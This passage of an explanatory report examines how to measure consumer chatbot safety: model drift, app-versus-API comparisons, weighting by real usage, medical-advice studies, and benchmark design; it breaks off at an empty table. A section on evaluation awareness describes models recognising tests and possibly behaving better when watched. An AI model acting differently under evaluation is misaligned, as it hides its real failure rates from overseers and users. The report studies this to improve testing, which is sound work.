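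The delay comes mainly from journal publication, not slow testing. Modi and colleagues submitted their paper 18 days after their last test, and the journal's review and production took another four months. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT eight days before the journal received the final revision. OpenAI published its own comparison of the two GPT-5 versions without a journal, 24 days after releasing the newer one.

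A model retired from an app may still be available through the API. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it left the API unchanged for the time being, so researchers could still test the model there but not the product most people had used. Retirement can also disrupt a test in progress. Conversations begun with GPT-5.1 continued automatically on a newer model, so a tester who had spent weeks on one long conversation could have ended up with answers from two models.

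### "That finding is out of date"

OpenAI gave this reply to CCDH in October 2025, and OpenAI's own figures suggest the reply was at least partly right. Given the delays above, a company could say the same about almost any outside study. ChatGPT's release notes list changes to its Instant models on February 10, March 3, March 16 and May 28, 2026, so a paper that took 20 weeks to appear would nearly always describe an earlier version.

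A newer version isn't necessarily safer. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. That June it withdrew a version of o4-mini after less than a week because its monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. A dated release note therefore isn't enough to rebut a finding. The company has to show that the update fixed the failure in question.

Outsiders can partly check a claim that an update fixed a chatbot's failures by sending the same prompts to the current app and scoring the answers by the same rule. If the failures are still there, the update did not fix them. If they are gone, the update may be the reason, but so may a different account, router or filter. To tell which, researchers would need the old version and a record of which version produced each answer, and they usually have neither.

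A company can often still test a model it has replaced. In October 2025, OpenAI ran newly written tests on the August version of GPT-5, which it had already replaced in ChatGPT. If it had the full list of CCDH's prompts, it could presumably have run them on both that version and its replacement. When a company calls a finding outdated without publishing such a comparison, it asks the public to trust a claim that it could probably support with evidence.

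If an update makes CCDH's failure rate obsolete, it also makes obsolete the favourable safety scores that OpenAI published at launch. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI notes that the figures for models already in use come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those it first published.

### Testing every route at the same moment

Drift can also spoil a comparison between the app and the API. Let $P$ be the failure rate through the API and $A$ the rate in the app. If researchers test the API in March and the app in May, the difference they measure is

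$$P_{\text{March}}-A_{\text{May}}=(P_{\text{May}}-A_{\text{May}})+(P_{\text{March}}-P_{\text{May}})$$

When researchers test a chatbot through the API and the app at different times, the difference in results combines the effect of the access route with drift, the change in the product between tests. Suppose the true rate of unsafe responses is 40% by both routes in March, and an update in April lowers both to 25%. Researchers who tested the API in March and the app after the update would find 40% and 25%, and might wrongly credit the app's filters with the 15-point improvement. If they send each prompt by both routes at the same moment, drift does not affect the comparison.

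Wang and colleagues sent their questions this way, and the precaution mattered because OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant on March 16, ten days after they started collecting data. If OpenAI updated the app and the API together, both would have been on the same version for any given question. If the update reached one before the other, the measured gap would be real but temporary.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), another comparison of ChatGPT's app and API, collected all its answers within one week. A short collection period is easier to arrange and removes most of the risk that the product will change during the test, but the o4-mini version that OpenAI withdrew in June 2025 was available for less than a week.

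Researchers comparing results from two dates can't rely on simultaneous testing, so they need something that stays the same, such as an API model with a date in its name. Wang and colleagues' list includes one, gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, alongside gpt-5.3-chat-latest, whose name has no fixed date. If a team retests the dated model along with the updated chatbot and the dated model's results also shift, the cause is probably the grader, the simulated user or some other part of the test. Kirgis and colleagues' retest used ChatGPT-4o for this purpose, although its API name also ended in "latest" and could have pointed to a new version.

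## From a test result to risk in real use

Even a test of the current app, with plenty of prompts and a reliable grader, measures only how the chatbot answered the tester's messages. Real users send a different mix of messages, and the harm depends partly on what they do with the answers.

### Four claims a study can make

Studies of chatbot safety make claims of four kinds, and each kind needs different evidence.

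| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This failure can happen | One complete record of a conversation, with the product, account and date |
| It happens at this rate | A sample from a defined kind of conversation, a count of all the answers including the harmless ones, and a grader with known error rates |
| Product A is safer than product B | The same prompts, scoring rule and dates for both, comparable accounts, and a difference too large to be chance |
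| This product is safe | Low failure rates for every serious harm and kind of user, an agreed limit on acceptable risk, and new tests as the product changes |

One well-documented failure is enough to show that a chatbot can fail. The Center for Countering Digital Hate got harmful answers from ChatGPT on the account of an invented 13-year-old in Dublin, and those answers showed this regardless of how many harmless ones came with them. The record must be complete, though, because an earlier message might have told the chatbot to play a role.

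A single failure in a test shows almost nothing about how often a chatbot fails. Suppose one chatbot fails on a question once in 5 tries and another once in 10,000. A tester who keeps asking until something goes wrong could end up with the same conversation from both. A single failure also can't show that one product is less safe than another, because testers may have tried harder with the one that failed.

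A claim that a product is safe is the hardest to support, because it covers conversations nobody has tested. It also depends on how much risk people will accept. A single failure refutes it only if "safe" means the product never fails.

Some tests are good for one claim and poor for another. OpenAI's deliberately hard prompts, for example, can help compare two versions of a model, because a test that models nearly always passed would leave little room to show an improvement. But models will fail much more often on these prompts than in ordinary use.

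### How the mix of conversations changes the rate

To get from test results to a rate in real use, a researcher has to weight them. Let $w_k$ be the share of conversations that are of kind $k$, and $f_k$ the failure rate for that kind. The overall rate is

$$R=\sum_k w_k f_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

The suicide-related questions that Cantor and colleagues put to five chatbots show how much the weights matter. In the apps, the chatbots gave direct answers to 4.6% of very-high-risk questions and 48.4% of high-risk ones. Treat the five as a single chatbot, and suppose that 90% of the questions it receives are very high risk and 10% are high risk. The rate of direct answers is then

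$$0.9\times4.6\%+0.1\times48.4\%\approx9\%$$

With the proportions reversed, it is

$$0.1\times4.6\%+0.9\times48.4\%\approx44\%$$

Two testers could therefore report 9% and 44% for the same chatbot on the same day without either making a mistake. The list with more of the most dangerous questions gives the lower rate and makes the chatbot look safer, because the chatbot refuses those questions more reliably.

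Neither mix describes real use, in which most conversations have nothing to do with suicide. If one conversation in 1,000 contained a question of these two kinds, in the 10/90 mix, direct answers would occur in about 0.044% of all conversations. A company could truthfully quote 0.04% of all conversations, and a campaign group 44% of those containing such a question, so a rate means little without a description of the conversations it covers.

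The mix can also change which product looks more cautious. In the app tests, ChatGPT directly answered 5.8% of very-high-risk questions and about 77% of the others. Claude answered none of the very-high-risk questions but 86% of the others. On Cantor and colleagues' list, where a fifth of the questions are very high risk, ChatGPT gives fewer direct answers overall. If very-high-risk questions made up more than about 62% of the list, Claude would give fewer. (A direct answer to a low-risk question is usually welcome, so neither order shows which chatbot is safer.)

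Weighting can't correct for unrealistic prompts within a category. The 4.6% comes from only six questions, and a real person at very high risk might write several rambling messages instead of one clear question. A researcher would need to know how common each kind of conversation is and what the messages in it look like. The companies have this information but publish only a little of it, about how common each kind of conversation is.

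### What companies publish about real use

#### Conversations about elections

In October 2026 Anthropic analysed 250,000 Claude conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.51% were about elections or voting. Users asked whom or what to vote for in 0.01% of conversations, and 0.002% contained requests that broke the company's election rules. Even if the whole sample was American, the last two figures represent only about 25 and 5 conversations. The smaller could easily have been half or twice as large in another sample.

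Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports very different shares a few weeks later. On Election Day, about 10% of US conversations touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the earlier share.

According to Gardner's October figures, Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer to one in three questions about how and when to vote. If that rate stayed the same and these questions grew in line with election conversations generally, the share of conversations containing such an error would have been about ten times as large on Election Day, when voters had the least time to discover it.

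In judicial races, ballot measures and other lower-profile contests, users were much more likely to want help weighing their options or deciding how to vote. A test about well-known candidates would give too little weight to those requests.

The measured share of political conversations depends as much on how politics is defined as on when the data were collected. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) used data that Anthropic had released for April and May 2026. It found that politics made up about half a percent of US conversations, less than a tenth of Anthropic's 5.75% for October. Politics ranked 66th out of 189 topics, level with home furnishing.

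A likely reason for the gap is that Free Systems counted conversations mainly about politics, while Anthropic counted any that touched on politics or social issues. The approaching election doesn't explain much of it, since conversations about elections and voting were only 0.51% of the October total. A researcher's estimates could differ by a factor of 11 depending on whether they used Free Systems' or Anthropic's figure as a weight.

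#### Users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.07% showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people are in more than one of these groups.

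ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. The first two percentages therefore represent about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

With so many users, even a rare failure can affect a lot of people. If ChatGPT gave a bad answer to 1% of the 1.2 million, 12,000 people would get one every week. At that rate, a researcher who tested the same kind of conversation 100 times would have about a 37% chance of seeing no failures.

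OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change the estimates. If its detection system wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 users who showed no such signs, about a third of the 0.15% would be false alarms. The system also misses some people, which lowers the estimate.

OpenAI also estimated how much its October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced bad answers in real conversations. The table compares those estimates with the reductions on OpenAI's tests of hard conversations, calculated from its published scores. In both, a bad answer is one that did not fully follow OpenAI's rules for the subject.

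| Subject | Fewer bad answers, hard tests | Fewer bad answers, real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | about 80% |

The hard tests correctly showed an improvement on all three subjects, but for two of them the improvement was larger in the tests than in real conversations. In an earlier comparison by OpenAI, the results from testing and real use were closer. GPT-5's main model scored 64% lower than GPT-4o on a fixed test of sycophancy, and in early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

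These are all relative changes. OpenAI did not publish the share of real conversations about suicide that got a bad answer before or after the update. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people received one answer, 84,000 people a week would still get a bad answer in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

#### Why outsiders can't check the figures

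To check a figure like OpenAI's 0.15%, an independent team would have to relabel a random sample of conversations. Only the company can draw that sample, and it has good reason not to share it, since few people would want strangers to read what they wrote about suicide. Public collections of conversations exist, but they contain more casual and creative use than the companies' own traffic.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes an attempted compromise. In spring 2026, research groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation nonprofit METR each wrote questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. Claude read the conversations and answered the questions. The researchers received only the resulting categories and percentages, but they could publish findings that Anthropic didn't like.

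The pilot made an advance by letting outsiders ask their own questions, but they could not verify the answers because they could not see the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude's labels can overstate problems. If a question requires Claude to name a fault in every conversation, it will name one even where nothing went wrong. Anthropic removed the results for one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled Claude.

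Anthropic also withheld or edited some categories that described how users had got around its safeguards. These categories covered less than 5% of conversations in each study. This is understandable, but a safety researcher would particularly want to know about those conversations. The three groups studied how people work with AI, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves them, so the pilot produced no failure rates for risky questions.

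### Medical advice and the people who use it

Better usage data would still not show what people do with a chatbot's answers, which matters a great deal in medicine. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how chatbots advise patients on seeking care, cites a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of US adults said they had used chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

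*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean and colleagues, 2026) compared how well chatbots did alone with how well people did using them. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening brain haemorrhage (Reuters, 2026). The 1,298 participants were all based in the UK (404 Media, *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds*, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or any source they liked. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital.

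When tested alone, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%, according to the summary of the study in *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a benchmark of medical consultations. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that these users chose the right course of action in less than 44% of cases. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

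The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* gives three reasons. Participants often didn't know which details the chatbot needed, slight changes in their questions produced very different answers, and many answers mixed good advice with bad. Standard tests can hide the first problem by putting all the relevant details in the prompt, and the third by using an expert grader who spots the good advice in a mixed answer.

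The result shows that a 95% score for a model tested on its own is poor evidence that the model will help the people who use it. The gap of 60 percentage points is not the chatbots' failure rate, since some participants might have misunderstood even a perfect answer. The result also does not show that using a chatbot made people's decisions worse, because the control group did about as well.

The participants were also acting out scenarios. Someone with a real headache knows how it feels and has more reason to keep asking questions, but may be frightened or confused.

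All three models date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current chatbots. *MedRoundsQA* offers more recent evidence from simulated consultations, in which models had to gather information over several turns and were less accurate than on single-turn questions. One model stopped after five turns and was right only 25% of the time. But the benchmark had no human patients, so it can't show whether people would recognise and follow good advice.

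Researchers also dispute how realistic the test was in a different *Nature Medicine* study. *CARE-Bench* reports that Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of minor cases that people could treat at home. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the researchers made the chatbot choose from four lettered options and stopped it from asking questions. To examine the effect of the format, they gave five newer models 17 scenarios, both as exam questions and as messages like those a patient might write. Their study had no human participants either, so it does not replicate Bean and colleagues' work.

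Even if the two error rates for ChatGPT Health were right, their effect would depend on who uses it. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 users had an emergency and the other 950 had a minor complaint. The tool would understate the urgency for about 26 people and overstate it for about 616. The overall error rate would be 64%, and most of the errors would send people to a doctor unnecessarily, although the 26 missed emergencies would probably do more harm.

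### When a model recognises a test

A test can also mislead if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They gave each model transcripts of 413 test conversations and 333 real ones, about two-thirds of them chats and the rest mostly coding sessions. They then asked the model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need. The transcript's score, $S$, was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

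The team reports a measure called AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(S_{\text{test}}>S_{\text{real}})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(S_{\text{test}}=S_{\text{real}})$$

Random guessing would score 0.5, and a model that always separated the two would score 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest among the company's models tested.

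An AUROC of 0.89 does not mean that the model recognises 89% of tests. In a separate experiment, six models gave real coding sessions an average score of about 0.5, so around half of their answers wrongly classed the session as a test. Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were seeing a test, which probably makes recognition more likely than in an ordinary chat. They treat their results as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted.

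*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines models' internal activity instead of asking them whether a prompt is a test. In six models, a simple classifier could use this activity to separate test prompts from prompts written by real users. This shows that the models' activity contains information that distinguishes the two, but the classifier might be detecting a difference in style or subject that doesn't affect the models' answers.

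#### Whether recognition changes the answers

Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which strengthening or suppressing models' internal signals associated with being tested changed their safety-related behaviour. This is good evidence that recognising a test can affect how a model behaves. It doesn't show how often a consumer chatbot gives a different answer because a message looks like a test, and Li and colleagues leave open whether models act on what they recognise without being asked.

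The effect could be large even if it occurs only in recognised tests. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot fails on 15% of risky messages it treats as real and 5% of those it treats as tests. If it recognises 80% of a researcher's prompts, the measured failure rate will be

$$0.8\times5\%+0.2\times15\%=7\%$$

which is less than half the 15% that users would face if it took all their messages as real. The error could also go the other way, since a model might behave worse if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

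Test recognition is a particular problem when comparing model versions. If a newer model recognises more tests and behaves better when it does, its failure rate will fall even if users are no safer. Documented failures are less affected, because they still show that the model can produce the harmful answer.

Tests of consumer chatbots may be harder for a model to recognise than some other safety tests. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), a study of coding agents by the UK AI Security Institute, notes that some tasks may inevitably be recognisable as tests, because companies probably don't yet use models for anything so high-stakes. By contrast, people do ask chatbots about suicide and extreme diets. The wording may be more of a clue than the subject, for instance if the message is a complete, neatly phrased question with no context.

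#### Tests built from real conversations

Researchers can make a test more realistic by starting with a real conversation. In a method published on OpenAI's alignment blog in 2025, Williams, Raymond and Carroll remove the chatbot's last reply and have the model under test write a new one. The user's messages are then genuine, with the typos, digressions and missing details that a tester might not think to reproduce.

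Before launching GPT-5, OpenAI tested it on multi-turn conversations representative of real use. But it also made this set deliberately hard, so the failure rates don't match those in ordinary use. A random sample would be better for estimating a rate, though it would have to be very large to include enough conversations about rare dangers.

Rebuilt conversations can also retain traces of the model that took part in the original. Li and colleagues found that conversations with Claude looked more like real use to every model they tested, whichever company had made it. The difference remained even when another model rewrote up to the last nine messages. The researchers recommend using conversations with models from the same family as the one being tested.

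The method is also weaker in long conversations, because the user's later messages respond to what the old chatbot wrote and can't show how the person would have reacted to the new one. If the old chatbot encouraged a dangerous diet and the user became more determined, the new chatbot starts from a situation that it might have prevented.

Outside researchers can use this method only with conversations that people have made public or agreed to share. People who ask a chatbot about ending their life are unlikely to do either, so these researchers probably see few of the conversations that matter most for safety.

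## What a reproducible benchmark for consumer chatbots would require

Outside researchers can do little about the conversations they never see, but they could make their own tests much easier to repeat. If they save every answer, another team can rescore them, check the arithmetic and expect almost the same result. A team that reruns the whole test can expect only a similar result, because the chatbot's answers vary and the company may have changed the product.

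### The parts of a specification

The table lists eight parts of a benchmark and how closely another team could repeat each one.

| Part | Repeatable exactly | Repeatable only approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Named product as the target | Product, plan and platform | Served model, unless the company discloses it |
| App and API tested together | Messages and the timing of each pair | Match between the app's model and the API's |
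| Record of account, settings, place and date | Registered age, visible settings, country | Account history, hidden experiments, routing |
| Varied prompts with repeats | Text of the prompts, number of runs | Answers |
| Published conversation method | Fixed scripts, instructions for a simulated user | What the simulated user or human tester writes |
| Checked graders | Scoring rule, hand-labelled examples | New scores from people or models |
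| Stated uncertainty | Calculation from the saved scores | How well the prompts represent real questions |
| Scheduled retests | Prompts, rule and timetable | The product, which may have changed |

A benchmark needs a precise question, because the question determines many of the later choices. For example, "How often does the free ChatGPT website give harmful dieting advice to an account registered to a 13-year-old?" specifies the plan, account and subject to use, while "Is ChatGPT safe for teenagers?" is too vague to test.

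The prompts should vary in form as well as subject. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). Leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly, but most still helped too readily with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. A list of direct questions about suicide would miss this failure.

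#### Repeating a conversation

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a good way to control long conversations. The study tested 18 chatbots through APIs, using a model to play teenagers aged 13 to 17 in scenarios written by clinicians. When a chatbot refused a request, for example, the software copied the conversation, then had the teenager accept the refusal in one copy and keep pushing in another. Because the copies had the same history, any later difference came from the teenager's behaviour or from chance. Pushing back raised the failure rate on mental health diagnosis by 11.8 percentage points when the chatbot had no special instructions about teenagers.

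A tester can easily copy a conversation through an API, because they supply the whole history with each request. In an app, the tester may have to restart the conversation and may get different answers along the way. The comparison also leaves out conversations in which the chatbot never refused, so it provides little information about the most permissive chatbots.

To repeat a test with a simulated user, another team needs the simulated user's instructions and the exact version of the model that played the user. The supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a study of mental health conversations, contains the instructions for its simulated users, the behaviours its grader scored and the instruction sheet for the clinicians who checked the grader. With these, another team could at least repeat the procedure, even if the conversations went differently.

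#### Checking the grader

Mock and colleagues' check of their model grader shows why one agreement figure isn't enough. Ten clinicians reviewed 30 conversations, and the grader matched the majority view on 91% of 612 judgements. Most of those judgements only concerned whether a safety criterion applied to the conversation. On the 58 that concerned how well the chatbot had responded, agreement was more modest, with an alpha of 0.66. A benchmark should report agreement on response quality separately, because its failure rate depends on those judgements.

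A benchmark should also state the unit of its failure rate. Mock and colleagues report an overall rate of 43.3%, but they counted a chatbot as failing a criterion if it failed in any copy of a scenario. When they compared teenagers who accepted help with those who declined it, the rates were 19.9% and 23.7%. The chance of failure in one conversation is therefore probably far below 43.3%.

#### Retesting on a schedule

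Some retests can be small. Full Fact, a UK fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* analyses the answers to 22 of those questions. The project measures the quality of information rather than harm, but a safety team could use the same schedule.

Suppose the team sends 30 fixed prompts to an app once a day, and its answers vary as much as the ChatGPT app's did in Cantor and colleagues' study of suicide-related questions. The standard error of a week's average would be about 1.7 percentage points. A difference of more than about 5 points between two weekly averages would be unlikely to arise by chance, and the team could run the full benchmark to investigate.

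Each retest should report results for each kind of harm separately. Steel and colleagues found that one Gemini update left the overall failure rate roughly unchanged, while failure rates rose for some harms and fell for others.

### A record that a study could fill in

Wang and colleagues divide the path from a user's message to the displayed answer into nine layers, including account routing, hidden instructions and the model itself. For each layer they list what they held constant, what they varied and what they couldn't observe. The record below applies the same idea to a safety test of an invented product.

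| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How often does the app give harmful dieting advice to a 13-year-old? |
| Product and routes | ExampleChat website, free plan, and the same company's API |
| Model | App shows "Example 4", exact version unknown. API model is example-4-2026-11-02 |
| Accounts | Four new accounts, two registered to users aged 13 and two to users aged 30. Teen accounts linked to a parent for 48 hours before testing |
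| App settings | Memory off, training on conversations off, everything else at default |
| API settings | No system prompt, temperature 1, default reasoning, search off |
| Place and language | Dublin, English |
| Dates | December 1–6, 2026, with a time for every message |
| Prompts | 100 risky and 100 harmless, half published and half secret, with the source of each |
| Runs | 160 prompts once and a random 40 five times |
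| Conversation | Up to 20 turns. Simulated user's model version, full instructions and rule for stopping |
| Scoring | Full text of the rule, grader's version, 300 answers labelled by two clinicians |
| Grader's errors | Share of harmful answers missed and share of safe answers wrongly flagged, for each route |
| Incomplete runs | 6 blocked messages, 2 technical errors, 1 suspended account, and how each counted |
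| Results | Counts and 95% intervals for each harm, account type and route |
| Known changes | Company's release notes checked daily, none published during the test |
| Unknown | Routing, filters, hidden experiments |
| Funding and contact | Who paid, what the company learned before publication and when |

The rule for counting incomplete runs can change the result considerably. Suppose a team plans 100 conversations, but the company suspends its account after 80, and 30 of those were failures. The failure rate is 30% if the team counts the missing 20 as safe and 37.5% if it leaves them out. Either choice can be reasonable, but readers need to know which one the team made.

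Entries marked "unknown" are also useful. If two studies disagree and both list the model version as unknown, readers can see that a difference in model might explain the disagreement. Without those entries, they might assume that both teams had tested the same model.

### The time a test takes

Wang and colleagues' cap of 150 queries every three hours makes a large test slow, and they also waited two hours whenever they hit a company's limit. Without any such waits, the time needed to run 200 prompts five times each is

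$$\frac{200\times5}{150}\times3\text{ hours}=20\text{ hours}$$

If each run were a 20-turn conversation, the test would need 20,000 messages and take about 400 hours, or nearly 17 days without a break. The product could easily change in that time. In March 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's Instant models twice within 13 days.

Running each prompt fewer times would save most of the testing time and reduce precision only slightly. If the conversations varied as much as ChatGPT's app answers did in Cantor and colleagues' study, the 95% margin of error would be about ±6.1 points with five runs of each prompt and ±6.8 with one. Running each conversation once would take 80 hours. The plan in the record above, which runs 160 prompts once and 40 prompts five times, would take 144 hours, or six days, and would also show how consistent the chatbot was.

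These figures apply only if a program can send the messages. Lipphardt and colleagues tried to submit queries through Gemini's and ChatGPT's websites with Selenium, a tool that controls a web browser, but could not. The reason the chatbot gave was protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic. The team then entered all 200 app prompts by hand. At two minutes per message, 20,000 messages would take one person nearly 17 forty-hour weeks.

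Terms of service are another obstacle. Wang and colleagues released their software as an open tool, with instructions to limit the request rate and comply with applicable terms and laws. Where the terms forbid automation, a researcher can't use the tool without violating those instructions.

### Public and secret prompts

Publishing the prompts lets anyone judge whether they are fair and run them again. But a company may also train its model on them, either deliberately or by collecting them from the web with other training data. The model's score may then improve without the chatbot becoming safer in other conversations.

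If the prompts are secret, outsiders have to trust the testers. A team could choose prompts that make one company look bad, and nobody else could tell. Prompts also become less secret with use, because each one reaches the company's servers when a tester sends it. Testers can switch off training on their conversations where the app allows it, but they can't check what the company keeps.

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, combines the two approaches, with 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test in each language. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reports that the models under test get no advance access to the private prompts or the grader. However, outsiders can't easily check this, and MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists people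 from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the benchmark's working group members. Their expertise is useful, but the public needs to know who can see the private prompts.

Using both public and private prompts can also reveal whether a model was trained on the public ones. If testers randomly split one pool of prompts into public and private halves, a model trained on neither should fail about equally often on both. With 12,000 prompts in each half and a failure rate of 2%, chance would be unlikely to produce a gap of more than about 0.35 percentage points. With 200 in each half and a failure rate of 20%, chance could produce a gap of nearly 8 points, so a benchmark that small would detect only large effects of training.

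Testers can make secret prompts easier to trust by publishing a cryptographic hash of the list before the test. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a small edit to the file produces a different code. When the testers retire the prompts and release them a year later, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the list hasn't changed. The hash doesn't show that the prompts were fair, so independent reviewers would still have to read them in confidence before the test.

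Some prompts may never be suitable for release. Mock and colleagues published their scoring rules and methods but withheld the full scenarios, some of which involve requests for suicide methods or disclosures of abuse. MLCommons keeps the texts of its attacks private to prevent misuse. Gray Swan publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of safety tests on 78 model releases, but keeps the prompts private so that they stay out of training data. Publishing old prompts once they are retired would address Gray Swan's concern but not the risk of misuse. For dangerous prompts, giving approved researchers access is probably the best available check.

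Public tests are still useful to developers. KORA, a project that measures child safety in AI products, offers its benchmark as free, open-source software. The company Pebble used the results to choose a new model provider, then revised its system prompt and ran the benchmark again. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but the second score is probably too favourable because Pebble had adjusted the product to the test. Testing with a secret set of prompts could show whether the improvement extended to new conversations.

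### How existing tests compare

AILuminate is larger than most academic studies, with results for 109 models across its family of benchmarks. Its safety test covers twelve kinds of hazard, but it tests models, not finished consumer apps, and sends only single messages.

The MLCommons grades also depend on a reference system. A model is "Very Good" if it gives fewer than half as many violating answers as the reference, and "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many. If the reference gives violating answers 2% of the time and a model does so 0.8% of the time, the model is Very Good. If MLCommons switched to a reference with a 1% rate, the same answers would earn the model only a Good. A long-running series of tests therefore needs the counts of violating answers behind the grades.

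The top grade, "Excellent", requires violations in fewer than 0.1% of answers, or fewer than 12 on 12,000 prompts. A grader that wrongly flagged 0.5% of safe answers would produce about 60 false alarms, enough to keep a perfectly safe model from earning the grade. People would have to check every flagged answer, which is feasible when there are so few. A good grade on ordinary prompts is also weak evidence that a model will resist deliberate attacks. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, safety performance fell for every model when testers used AILuminate's adversarial prompts.

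The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), launched on December 1, accounts for chatbots that refuse too much. It combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests on the same subjects that it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. But very different models can get the same score. If refusals counted double, a model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score 80, as would one that refused 75% and answered 90%. Users need both rates to choose between them.

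Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their companies' APIs and leaves subjects such as sycophancy and manipulation for later versions of its index. The index is useful to businesses choosing a model, but it doesn't show a parent how an app responds to a teenager.

#### Tests for young people and mental health

Mock and colleagues also used APIs, so their study has some of the same limits. In half of the conversations, they added a system prompt based on OpenAI's published principles for users under 18, which lowered the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. They call the prompt an approximation, because many companies keep their real instructions for young users secret. Because the prompt had such a large effect, neither rate reliably shows how often the apps would fail.

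Clinicians, but no adolescents, checked whether the simulated teenagers in the study were realistic. Many evaluations lack even clinical expertise. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study of how child-safety experts judge chatbots, points out that many developers of evaluations don't consult the people concerned, and that involving children directly is difficult, especially those in vulnerable circumstances.

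KORA Apps comes closer to testing the real product because it examines each app through its ordinary interface with the default safeguards on. A model plays a child aged 10–12 or 13–17 in a multi-turn conversation, and another model scores the conversation 0, 1 or 2. The project also makes 22 checks of the product's design, including its app-store listing, sign-up process and settings, which a test of answers alone would miss. KORA's *We evaluated the AI apps kids use* acknowledges that the simulated child may not talk like a real one, that the conversations are too short to show an attachment forming over weeks, and that the tests cover only English in the United States.

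Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute uses accounts registered to teenagers, often repeats prompts, and asks companies for information before it begins. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that the final rating reflects expert judgement rather than a formula. This prevents good results on minor matters from cancelling out a potentially fatal failure. But another team could get the same answers and rate the product differently, so the underlying counts are better evidence of change than the rating.

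Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute gets part of its funding from industry, including some of the companies whose products it tests, and says it has full editorial independence. Its annual budget is $20 million, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (2026). Even so, Common Sense Media's *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* acknowledges that a full assessment can take weeks, during which the product may change. The institute also plans to build open-source evaluations that developers can run themselves.

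#### Company results and open tools

Companies can test models and filters that outsiders can't reach, and they sometimes publish unfavourable results. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, though its reviewers judged the sexual exploitation failures to be low in severity. But OpenAI used its own prompts, rules and model graders, so outsiders could not repeat the test.

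The same document shows how to replace an old test without losing the ability to compare new results with earlier ones. OpenAI's standard set of forbidden requests had become so easy that it no longer distinguished between models. The company introduced a harder set of multi-turn conversations and published results for both sets before retiring the old one. Running the same models on both sets shows how the two sets of scores relate.

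Wang and colleagues' tool can send the same prompt to the app and the API within seconds, a capability most of these tests lack. A safety benchmark could use the tool but would need new test material, because their study included no harmful requests or long conversations. The table lists each effort's main gap.

| Effort | What it tests | Main gap for a consumer benchmark |
|---|---|---|
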